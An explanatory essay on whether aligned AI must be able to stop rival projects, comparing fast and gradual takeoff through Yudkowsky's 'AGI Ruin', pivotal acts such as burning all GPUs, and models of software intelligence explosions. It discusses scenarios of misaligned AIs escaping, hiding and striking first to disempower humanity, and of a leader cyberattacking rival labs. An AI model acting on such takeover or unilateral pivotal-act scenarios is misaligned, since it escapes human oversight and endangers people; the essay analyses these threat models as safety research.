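# Must aligned AI be able to stop rivals if takeoff is gradual?

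## What is the claim that aligned AI must be able to stop rivals?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of it concerns how to train a single system and how to tell whether its good behaviour will last as it becomes more capable. But several companies and governments are building advanced AI at once. Even if one of them aligns its own system, another may produce a misaligned one, which pursues goals nobody intended. If that system is capable enough, it could kill or disempower people everywhere, including those whose own AI is aligned.

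Some researchers conclude from this that aligning a weak AI achieves almost nothing. They think alignment has to succeed on a system with rival-stopping power, meaning the ability to prevent all other actors from building or running a catastrophically misaligned AI. If they are right, the alignment problem is a good deal harder, because mistakes in aligning an AI that could police the world's computing would be far more dangerous than mistakes in aligning one that does useful research under supervision.

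The best-known statement of the view is *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in every kind of intellectual work. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and points 4 to 7 contain the argument about rivals.

### Points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*

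Yudkowsky sets a low bar for what counts as aligned. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he argues that the AGI must be very powerful, and that even this much safety is hard to achieve at that level of power.

In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. As the methods improve, doing so takes a smaller share of the world's computing power, so weaker and weaker actors become capable of it. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would postpone the deadline but not remove it. Removing it would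 require progress in both hardware and software to stop completely worldwide.

A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a later point-by-point review of the essay, objects to reading point 4 as a flat statement that cooperation is impossible. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky allows that the large actors might see the danger and wait, perhaps under a treaty that would help a great deal, and claims only that somebody in some small country with enough GPUs will eventually build AGI.

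In point 5, Yudkowsky argues that a developer who builds a weak and therefore safe AI does not stop others from building a dangerous one. He compares the weak AI to a sponge, which is "passively safe" because it lacks the power to do harm. Building a sponge does not prevent Facebook AI Research (his stock example of an incautious laboratory) from destroying the world six months later, when it catches up with the leader. He says that people keep suggesting restricted, safe-sounding jobs for AI, and that he nearly always answers either that the job actually requires powerful cognition, which is not passively safe, or that restricting AI to that job would not stop the incautious laboratory.

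Yudkowsky concludes in point 6 that alignment succeeds only when an AI can safely carry out a "pivotal use", more commonly called a pivotal act. This is a single action, carried out with an aligned AI, so large that afterwards nobody else can destroy the world with an unaligned AGI. He argues that whoever has AGI must do this while only one or a few actors have it. Some writers stretch the term to cover long plans with many steps, or the founding of a global regulator strong enough to do the job. Yudkowsky uses narrower wording, describing a system that can do "some single very large thing".

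His example is "burn all GPUs". Readers have often taken it for a plan, but he says in the same paragraph that he does not advocate it. The machines that hunted down the chips would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make them needlessly difficult to align. Every pivotal use he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss, so he picked one that he could disown if anyone took offence. He offers it as a "mild overestimate" of the power required. If it were not an overestimate, he adds, burning the GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the correct thing to do.

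Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI. He asks how each proposal would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail, he says, because the system they describe either could not do anything so large or would no longer be easy to align. The example may understate one part of the task. Factories could replace the burnt chips within a few years, so whoever burned them would need a way to keep the new ones out of use, against the wishes of the owners and their governments.

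Point 7 rejects the remaining alternative, a pivotal *weak* use, meaning a task modest enough for a passively safe AI yet sufficient to stop every other project. Yudkowsky says that nobody has named one because none exists. He reasons that people cannot stop every other project today because their opponents do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. If an AI makes the difference, it must be doing something that people could not work out for themselves and were not close to working out, and an AI that can do that is no longer weak enough to be passively safe. He contrasts this with setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments, which he thinks would be "cool" but would leave Facebook AI Research to destroy the world on the same schedule. If somebody did stop Facebook, he thinks an eager open-source group would destroy the world a year later.

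The delays in these passages range from six months to three years, and Yudkowsky does not commit to any one of them. Each is an estimate of one actor's lead over the rest, and according to the argument, the leader must stop its rivals before that lead runs out.

MIRI has since changed its proposed solution but kept most of its account of the danger. *The Problem*, which MIRI published in 2025, repeats that incautious projects can race ahead when cautious ones halt voluntarily. MIRI now wants governments, rather than an aligned AI, to stop all rivals. It calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) and tight control over what goes into making it. Governments would have to act before any superintelligence exists.

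### Decisive strategic advantage

An actor who could burn every GPU on Earth would have something close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The power to stop rivals is narrower in principle, since it covers only one kind of activity by others, but the two may be hard to separate in practice. Governments and companies would resist, and an actor able to overcome all of them on chips could probably overcome them on other matters too.

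The definition sets a high standard, as a historical example shows. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Joshua Fox offered the example of the United States in 1945. It had a few atomic bombs, with more on the way, and he suggested it could have struck Soviet cities and gone on to dominate the world. Another participant doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might only have spurred it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace thought Fox's scenario plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world. A small group inside it would have found domination much harder.

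Fox's other example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology twice defeated states of millions. Other participants answered that European diseases were a major reason the Spanish won, and that many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI would recruit local allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions.

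A rival's AI could cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage. For example, it could destroy humanity and itself in the same attack, without dominating anything. So in Yudkowsky's argument, the protecting actor has to prevent such damage everywhere and for as long as the danger lasts, because a dangerous actor needs to cause it only once.

### Three ways in which takeoffs differ

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers call takeoffs fast or slow, hard or soft, sharp or smooth, and often mean different things by the same word. Takeoffs can differ in at least three ways: how much calendar time they take, whether progress comes in jumps, and whether one project leads or many advance together. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, likewise treats speed and continuity as separate factors.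 It also distinguishes both from timelines, which concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar time alone. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The length of a takeoff limits how people could respond, since a few days, for example, would be too short to pass a law or retrain a workforce.

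Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who became the leading critic of Yudkowsky's picture, proposed a different test in 2018. He and Yudkowsky debated it, among other things, in a long written exchange in 2021. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. Either would be extraordinary, since world output now grows by around 3 per cent a year. If the four-year doubling comes first, AI systems short of the most powerful kind will already have transformed the economy by the time the most powerful kind appears.

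Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in the exchange that he mainly expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days could count as the one-year doubling.

The word "slow" has caused confusion because a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can still be over quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table applies these assumptions, with human output fixed at 1.

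| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 150% |

Total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. Over the previous four years it rises from 1.01 to 2, which is just short of doubling, but any ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow by Christiano's test. It also has no jumps, since AI output rises by just under 10 per cent every month. Yet if output can stand in for ability, AI goes from matching all of humanity in year 4 to producing nine times as much in year 6. Bostrom would call that moderate, though most people living through it would call it fast.

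The same calculation shows that the test does not isolate continuity either. If AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the curve would be just as smooth, but total output would rise by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would fail the test.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains about this confusion and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. Its author expects smooth takeoffs to be shorter on average, because in a smooth takeoff AI speeds up AI development from an early stage. In the comments, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel recalls people who thought Christiano's view was the sensible, moderate one, although Christiano had compared takeoff to an industrial revolution a hundred times faster. If the original took 150 years, the faster one would take a year and a half. Another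 commenter thought Christiano meant something longer, perhaps five to ten years.

Christiano himself has never predicted a long takeoff. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he estimates that AI will take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, with a real chance that it takes months. By 2026 he gave only a 40 per cent chance that takeoff would be slow by his own test, according to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* who had just spoken to him.

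The critics of *AGI Ruin* picture a takeoff that is better described as "gradual" than "slow", because it may take only a few years. A gradual takeoff has no large jumps, and slightly weaker systems are in wide use before each stronger one arrives. A fast takeoff is so quick or so sudden that the world has little time to use the intermediate systems or adapt to them.

The remaining issue is how concentrated the takeoff is. One commenter on the post about "slow" takeoff finds the talk of smooth and sharp too abstract, and says the feature that stands out in any concrete scenario is whether takeoff happens inside a single project, company or country or is spread across many. Whether progress is continuous doesn't determine this. A single laboratory could improve its models steadily for months without showing them to anyone, and a sudden insight could appear in a public paper and help every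 developer in the same week.

### The objection from gradual takeoff

The usual contrast between gradual and sudden takeoff conflates several of these questions. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a gradual takeoff in which investment and capability increase continuously, and by the time AGI exists, the world already looks pretty crazy and the economy has been growing at a wild rate for some years. In a sudden takeoff, the arrival of AGI is more like a phase change.

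Critics of *AGI Ruin* say that points 5 to 7 assume a sudden takeoff. In those points, *AGI Ruin* compares a weak system, which is safe but changes nothing, with one strong enough to overpower everyone, and says very little about systems in between. In a gradual takeoff, most of the history happens while AIs are between those two levels. Before any developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, many developers will have built somewhat less capable ones, and people will have put those to work throughout the economy. Suppose most of these AIs are roughly aligned, meaning that they are imperfect but useful for the work people give them, and aren't trying to disempower anyone. They could then help with alignment research, repair insecure software, watch for dangerous projects, and strengthen the governments that have to deal with such projects. The careless developer who arrives six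 months late would be releasing a misaligned system into a world full of AIs nearly as capable as it is. No single aligned system would need the power to stop rivals, and, as Christiano puts it in his reply, no particular act would need to be pivotal.

By the summer of 2022, several professionals held similar views. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records how far eight members of the company's alignment team agreed with each point on the list. Points 4, 5 and 7 were among those that divided them most. On point 5, some agreed that a weak system does not end the period of risk, while others thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate. Point 6 was among the four they disagreed with most. The team thought the period of acute danger had to be brought to an end, but rejected the assumption that a small number of actors would do this through one discrete, unilateral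 action. Even the respondent who mostly agreed with point 6 disliked the word "act", because it suggests a single fast move, and thought that a strategy people could understand and carry out at their own pace would probably be enough.

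## Which steps of the argument need a fast takeoff or a single leader?

Yudkowsky's case for rival-stopping power rests on five premises. He doesn't list them in this form, but all five are in *AGI Ruin*:

1. Soon after one project can build dangerous AI, others can build it too.
2. One misaligned system anywhere can cause a catastrophe, whatever AI everyone else has.
3. No weak, passively safe use of AI can prevent that.
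4. Politics can't prevent it either, unless somebody has a very powerful AI.
5. For a while, so few actors have advanced AI that one of them can act against the rest.

If the first four premises are all true, a catastrophe will come sooner or later unless somebody uses a powerful aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. The fifth premise is about whether anybody will be able to do this.

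The world may need a project to stop its rivals even if no project can. If a critic showed that no project will ever get far enough ahead to overpower the others, that would refute premise 5 and rule out Yudkowsky's remedy, but the danger would remain. Anyone who thinks a gradual takeoff makes the world safer has to find a flaw in at least one of the first four premises.

A decisive lead therefore mainly affects whether an actor can stop its rivals, though it also somewhat reduces the need to stop them. If one actor stayed ahead forever, no rival would ever reach the dangerous level, so premise 1 would be false and there would be nobody to stop. Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up within a few years at most. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic about alignment, he gave a range of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI.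 He called this the best case, in which people had already solved many of the social difficulties. His argument needs only a temporary leader, or a small group of them, with others about to catch up.

### The premises in four cases

A takeoff may be fast or gradual, and either kind may have one leader whose system nobody else can match or many projects with systems of similar ability. The philosopher Magnus Vinding gives these four cases in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*

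Premise 1, that others soon catch up, doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single leader. It is true almost by definition when many projects are close together, but when there is one leader, it depends on how quickly diffusion brings the others level. The premise is least secure when takeoff is gradual and a single leader controls something the others can't easily get, such as the most advanced chips.

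Takeoff matters more to premise 2, that one misaligned system is enough. Yudkowsky supports it by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system could quickly acquire overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. His usual example is a system that designs self-replicating nanomachines, which spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. In a fast takeoff, a misaligned system that starts improving a few weeks before the others may be far more capable than they are by the time they notice it. In a gradual takeoff with many projects, it faces many systems about as capable as itself, and the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, compares such a system to a criminal in a society of mostly cooperative people. If attack is not much easier than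 defence and enough of the other AIs are aligned, they can contain the rogue system and shut it down. He also warns that the proportion of aligned AIs may fall over time, because competition could favour AIs that devote no resources to human welfare.

MIRI's researchers deny that their case depends on a fast takeoff. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, against a review by Clara Collier. He points out that the AIs in the book's main scenario can't improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares chose this deliberately to show that they didn't need an intelligence explosion. He adds that even a very rapid takeoff could involve several AIs advancing in parallel, and that Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a "hard call" whether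 a single AI will dominate. They say they could equally have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until they could successfully turn on people.

The book's alternative story, in which thousands of AIs wait to turn on people, shows that having many AIs is no protection if all of them are misaligned. The critics of *AGI Ruin* can accept this because they expect most systems to be roughly aligned.

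In her reply to Harms, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but she still thought its argument needed a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks overnight using several new techniques and works out how to escape. One commenter answered that Sable's abilities are new only in degree, and that real training runs also combine several large advances at once. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* sides more with Collier, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to broaden their case beyond a sudden takeoff but still sound as if they were assuming one.

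Collier also argued that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on conditions in the world. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but can't take over alone. Within that range, she thinks, much depends on how people with their own AIs respond. The two sides differ most over this middle range, where people would have time to respond if takeoff were gradual but not if it were fast.

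Premise 3, that no weak and safe use of AI is enough, is nearly certain in a fast takeoff, because people would have little time to use weak systems. It is more doubtful in a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky reasons that if a weak AI could solve the problem, people could already solve it themselves. That may be right about one system doing one task, but some work is beyond people only because there is too much of it. Human programmers know how to repair insecure software, but there are far too few of them to repair all of it. Many modest AI systems working for years could repair it all.

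Ngo also suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He was more open to an AI that only proved theorems, and said he would be extremely interested if such a system could save the world, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that.

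Time also matters to premise 4, that politics will fail. A gradual takeoff leaves time for laws, treaties and inspections that a fast one does not, though governments may not use it. A single leader would also make regulation easier, because there would be fewer parties to regulate. MIRI itself now campaigns for a worldwide ban, so it can't regard political failure as certain. Planning for a pivotal act could also make political failure more likely, since a project that expects a competitor to shut it down by force has a reason to hurry and to hide its work. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the case for one team forcibly shutting down all the others is flawed, and that the belief harms institutions that hold it.

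Only premise 5, that somebody can act against the rest, depends directly on having one leader or very few leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, ordinary political and economic competition would settle most of the outcome of a gradual takeoff, with "no real locus of control" except a few very large actors, such as the American and Chinese governments. These actors might still work together, so having many projects counts more strongly against one project acting alone than against a coalition acting.

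The table gives a judgement of each premise in each case, assuming that nobody has yet used AI to stop the others.

| Premise | Fast, one leader | Fast, many projects | Gradual, one leader | Gradual, many projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Others soon catch up | Likely | Almost certain | Depends on diffusion | Almost certain |
| 2. One misaligned system is enough | Likely if it is the leader's; less clear if it is a follower's | Likely, since a small head start counts for a lot | Depends on whose it is and on the offence-defence balance | Depends on the offence-defence balance |
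| 3. No weak, safe use is enough | Very likely | Very likely | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 4. Politics will fail | Likely | Very likely | Least likely | Uncertain |
| 5. Somebody can act against the rest | Likely | Only a coalition, and it has little time | Possible | Probably only a coalition |
| Need for rival-stopping power | Strong | Strongest | Weakest | Uncertain |
| Ability to exercise it | Greatest | Very small | Uncertain | Small |

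The worst combination is a fast takeoff with many projects, because the need to stop rivals is strongest and almost nobody can do it. Having a single leader makes Yudkowsky's remedy easier to carry out, but only if the leader's own system is aligned.

### A rival six months behind

The value of a lead depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose that on 1 January a project with an aligned system reaches the capability level at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. Its nearest rival is six months behind and careless.

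If both continue at today's pace, the rival reaches the same level on 1 July, by which time the leader has made six more months of progress. In January 2026, Beren estimated that training a successor model takes three to six months, so the leader would be one or two generations ahead. That lead would help with defence but would hardly be enough to overpower the rival, its government and everyone else.

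Now suppose that AI makes research ten times as fast for any project that has reached the dangerous level. The rival still reaches that level on 1 July, six months after the leader. By then, the leader has made progress that would take five years at today's pace. The rival's research then speeds up too, so the gap stays at five years of progress at today's pace.

According to Beren, for a lead to be decisive, capability must double in much less time than the gap to the nearest competitor. If the gap is *g* and the doubling time is *T*, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of *g*/*T*. With a six-month gap and a six-month doubling time, the leader is twice as capable. If progress is ten times faster and the gap is still six months, capability doubles about every 18 days and the factor is 2 to the power of 10, or roughly a thousand. Capability has no agreed unit, so the thousand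 is only illustrative, but for a fixed gap the advantage grows exponentially with the pace of progress.

The result changes if both projects speed up at once, perhaps because the leader sells its system to other developers. The leader is then still only six months of progress ahead, and the rival covers that gap in about 18 days, which is all the time the leader has to act.

The leader may also stop at the dangerous level because it doesn't know how to keep a stronger system aligned. This is close to what Yudkowsky fears. In the conversation with Ngo, he described a world in which too many actors hold code that becomes lethal once somebody turns up its intelligence. The careless rival catches up on 1 July and keeps going. By 1 August, it would be one month of progress ahead at today's pace, or ten months ahead at ten times that pace.

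| What happens after 1 January | Rival reaches the dangerous level | Leader's advantage at that moment, in progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue at today's pace | 1 July | 6 months |
| Each becomes ten times as fast on reaching the dangerous level | 1 July | 5 years |
| Both become ten times as fast at once | About 19 January | 6 months |
| Leader stops at the dangerous level | 1 July | None |

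A fast takeoff can make the leader more able to act against rivals, or leave it almost no time to do so. It can also make action more necessary, because a careless follower can overtake a cautious leader before anyone can respond.

Even a five-year advantage has to be used within six calendar months, and faster research doesn't speed up everything else by the same factor. Beren thinks a cyberattack on the competing laboratories would be the quickest way to use the advantage. He is sceptical about gaining political power in time, because elections come years apart, and he expects that cornering the market for computing would also take longer than the few months a close race allows.

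Ten times today's pace is at the high end of what some forecasters expect. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill says his best guess is three to five years of progress in one year once AI fully automates AI research. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal one and a half to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. He puts the probability of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10 to 20 per cent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is twenty times the normal pace, though for technology in general, not AI alone.

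### When does a pivotal act become necessary?

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a post by Eli Tyre, is the most systematic attempt to say when a pivotal act is needed. Tyre starts from the fact that a pivotal act is pre-emptive. People would have to prevent a hostile superintelligence from being switched on only if they could not defeat it afterwards. He then identifies three features of Yudkowsky's nanomachine example that make defence hopeless.

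One assumption is offence dominance, meaning that attacking is easier than defending. If people could build nanomachines that reliably destroyed hostile ones, building these defences would make at least as much sense as striking first.

The argument also assumes that intelligence counts for more than material resources. Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less smart AI would need to compensate. If a few more would be enough, people and their weaker but aligned AIs could hold off a smarter opponent, because they start with most of the world's resources. If no realistic number would be enough, even a slightly smarter enemy would be deadly.

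The last feature is a low starting cost. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a difficult development process, which has helped keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. Yudkowsky's nanomachines would cost a few hundred dollars, so no government could police them.

Tyre combines these into one condition. He says a pivotal act is necessary if the outcome of conflict between powerful AIs depends on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and use cheaply or quietly. The argument for a pivotal act fails as stated, he says, if this condition is false and takeoff is decentralised, so that the best system is never far ahead of the next best. Many relatively aligned AIs that did not collude with one another could then defeat even the strongest attacker.

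Tyre thinks a pivotal act is necessary even when many projects are close together, if a small advantage in intelligence wins wars and the weapons needed are cheap. This condition bears mostly on premise 2, because it describes when one misaligned system can defeat the rest. It also bears partly on premise 4, because governments can ban weapons that are expensive and conspicuous.

Tyre thinks the condition probably holds. An attacker can choose any method, while a defender must be ready for all of them, so a single method that favours attack may be enough. Similarly, a clever AI could begin in the one field where intelligence is decisive and use its gains to buy resources for the others. If no such field allowed a quick victory, it might spend months or years making money and building better products before attacking.

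One of Tyre's readers objected that few weapons in history have favoured the attacker so strongly. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. German submarines badly damaged Allied shipping in the First World War, but success in that theatre did not win Germany the war. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but suggested that attackers usually want to conquer their enemies rather than annihilate them, and that people may remember mainly the evenly matched conflicts because the others ended quickly or never began. The objection weakens his inference, because an advantage in one field leads to a global catastrophe only if the damage there is global or the attacker can carry the advantage into other fields.

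His other argument, which is harder to answer, is that each new generation of AI opens up new technologies, any of which might favour the attacker. If each generation had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a cheap and unstoppable weapon, the chance of at least one in twenty generations would be 64 per cent. A gradual takeoff gives defenders more time to prepare for each generation, but it does not reduce the number of generations.

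A commenter on the post asked whether the aligned side has to strike before a hostile AI exists. The aligned side might be able to wait until it can tell that an AI is hostile, then intervene before that AI has gathered enough resources to do much harm. This would still take considerable power, but the aligned side could leave harmless projects alone.

### Need without ability

If Tyre is right about conflict, a gradual takeoff may leave the world needing a pivotal act that nobody can carry out. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes such a world, assuming that developers align AGI to follow orders and that takeoff is fairly slow. In this scenario, the first AGI can't build machines to melt the world's chips, so its owners would have to sabotage other projects with software and then monitor everyone. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owners may not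 dare to try.

More and more people then control AGIs that can improve themselves. Herd compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by attacking even though all would be better off at peace. Someone eventually tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and strike first. The danger in this scenario comes from an obedient AGI with a vicious owner, so the power to stop rivals would have to work against aligned AIs as well as misaligned ones.

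A commenter saw a contradiction here. If the first to attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a successful first attack would be one. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker can't stop others from building new AIs that displace it. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve for both a first attack and a pivotal act, but replied that a feasible pivotal act may still be bloody, and that decent people would put it off while the worst actor went ahead. After the discussion, he came to think the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act despite the risk.

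The commenter's objection works against scenarios in which the attacker ends up ruling the world. It works less well against extinction, because an attacker that only wants to destroy doesn't need the lasting control that a protector needs. Many actors could therefore become able to cause extinction long before anyone can prevent it.

How far the protector falls short depends on what people expect of it. Another commenter on Herd's post noted that people use "pivotal act" to mean either taking control of the world forever or preventing any other AGI from taking control in the foreseeable future, and thought the second might be much easier. A coalition that could never take control of the world might still stop others from taking control, but it would also have to prevent attacks by those who only wanted to destroy.

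## How would a fast takeoff give one project a decisive lead?

A lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability if the leader's research speeds up well before its rivals' does. AI could cause this by taking over the research. Suppose the leading project builds a system that can do everything its human researchers do, and runs many copies of it at once. The copies find better ways to train AI. The project uses these methods to build a better system, whose copies find the next improvements sooner. The nearest rival still depends on people for much of its research. By the time its AI can take over, the leader may have gone through many rounds of improvement.

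In the fastest kind of takeoff, only software improves: the training algorithms, the data, the design of the models and the tools around them. The project can keep using the chips it has, so it doesn't have to wait years for a new factory, and it needs few partners. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) concludes that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also required AI to design and manufacture better chips would spread power across many countries and industries.

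### When does software progress keep accelerating?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what happens once AI can do every task in AI research, assuming the number of chips stays fixed. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips used for training can afterwards run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that they could run hundreds of thousands, and many millions within a few years. The first AIs able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But software efficiency was already doubling about every six months, so this handicap would not last long. They guessed that the AI researchers would cut the doubling time to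 a month or two.

That would be a single increase in speed. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work, and progress keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work needed for each improvement. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two AIs. The table shows three rounds of doubling in two cases. In the "fizzle", each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the "explosion" it takes one and a half times as many.

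| Round | AIs at work | Papers needed, fizzle | Months taken, fizzle | Papers needed, explosion | Months taken, explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the explosion, each round takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. If this continued, the number of AIs would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how far AI could progress beyond the first automated researchers before reaching them.

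The general condition depends on a ratio that Forethought calls *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software counts as having doubled when it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. To double software once, researchers have to double the total effort 1/*r* times. The work in each round is therefore 2 to the power of 1/*r* times the work in the round before, while the workforce is twice as large. Dividing one by the other gives the change in time:

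time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is greater than one, the same time if *r* is exactly one, and more time if *r* is less than one. The fizzle in the table corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6 and the explosion to about 1.7. If the first doubling after automation takes a month, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days with an *r* of 0.7, and 19, 12 and 7.6 days with an *r* of 3.

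The evidence doesn't show whether the true value is above or below one. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range, after allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments. Another estimate, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The underlying data measure how much efficiency researchers gained for their effort in particular fields. The results run from about 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with linear programming at 1.1 and image recognition at 1.4. Most of these fields are quite unlike the training of a general AI. The figures also leave out new abilities, and including them would raise the estimate.

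Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50 per cent chance that software alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The chance rises to about 75 per cent if AI also improves chip design, and to about 90 per cent if AI and robots also manufacture the chips. A software-only explosion, which would most favour a single project, is therefore the least likely of the three to keep accelerating.

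### What the ratio does to a three-month lead

Suppose a rival automates its research three months after the leader, has equally good chips, and learns nothing from the leader's discoveries. Each project's first doubling of software quality takes a month. Forethought's formula then gives the leader the following advantages, where 5 means its software is five times as good as the rival's.

| Value of *r* | Leader's advantage when the rival starts | Leader's advantage three months later |
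|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 55 |
| 2 | 68 | No finite answer |

In the last row, the leader's software becomes infinitely good after 102 days according to the formula, but unknown limits would have taken effect by then. Beren's rule compares the gap between two projects with the time capability takes to double. It assumes that the doubling time is constant, so it covers only the row where *r* is one. If *r* is lower, the leader's advantage shrinks even though both projects keep improving, and if *r* is higher, the advantage grows for as long as the acceleration lasts.

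The first column of results shows that when the rival starts, the leader is ahead in research output by a factor of 5 to 11 for any *r* between 0.7 and 1.2. Even a factor of 11 would probably not allow one project to overpower everybody else. The advantage becomes overwhelming only if *r* is well above one or the leader can keep its discoveries to itself for several more months.

A large lead is also possible without sustained acceleration. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling takes three days and *r* is 0.9. Progress slows from the start, but software still doubles about 30 times in the first year, which is roughly five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The second year adds a year and a half of progress at that pace, and the third adds about one year. In that case, the leader's best chance to act would come early, before a rival had made the same gains.

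### Limits on computing power and experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers will be waiting for results. Training is another obstacle because each new generation of models can take months to train, which is too long for a system to produce an improved successor in a week.

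Forethought accepts that both obstacles would slow things down but thinks an explosion could happen anyway. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so further improvements could keep shortening both as progress speeds up. This is a good answer for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but a weaker one for ideas whose value appears only in the largest models. A project that always uses most of its chips for its largest model will respond to better algorithms by training an even larger one, so it won't be able to run more full-scale tests than before. And if it uses a gain in efficiency to halve the training time, it can't use the same gain to make the model more capable.

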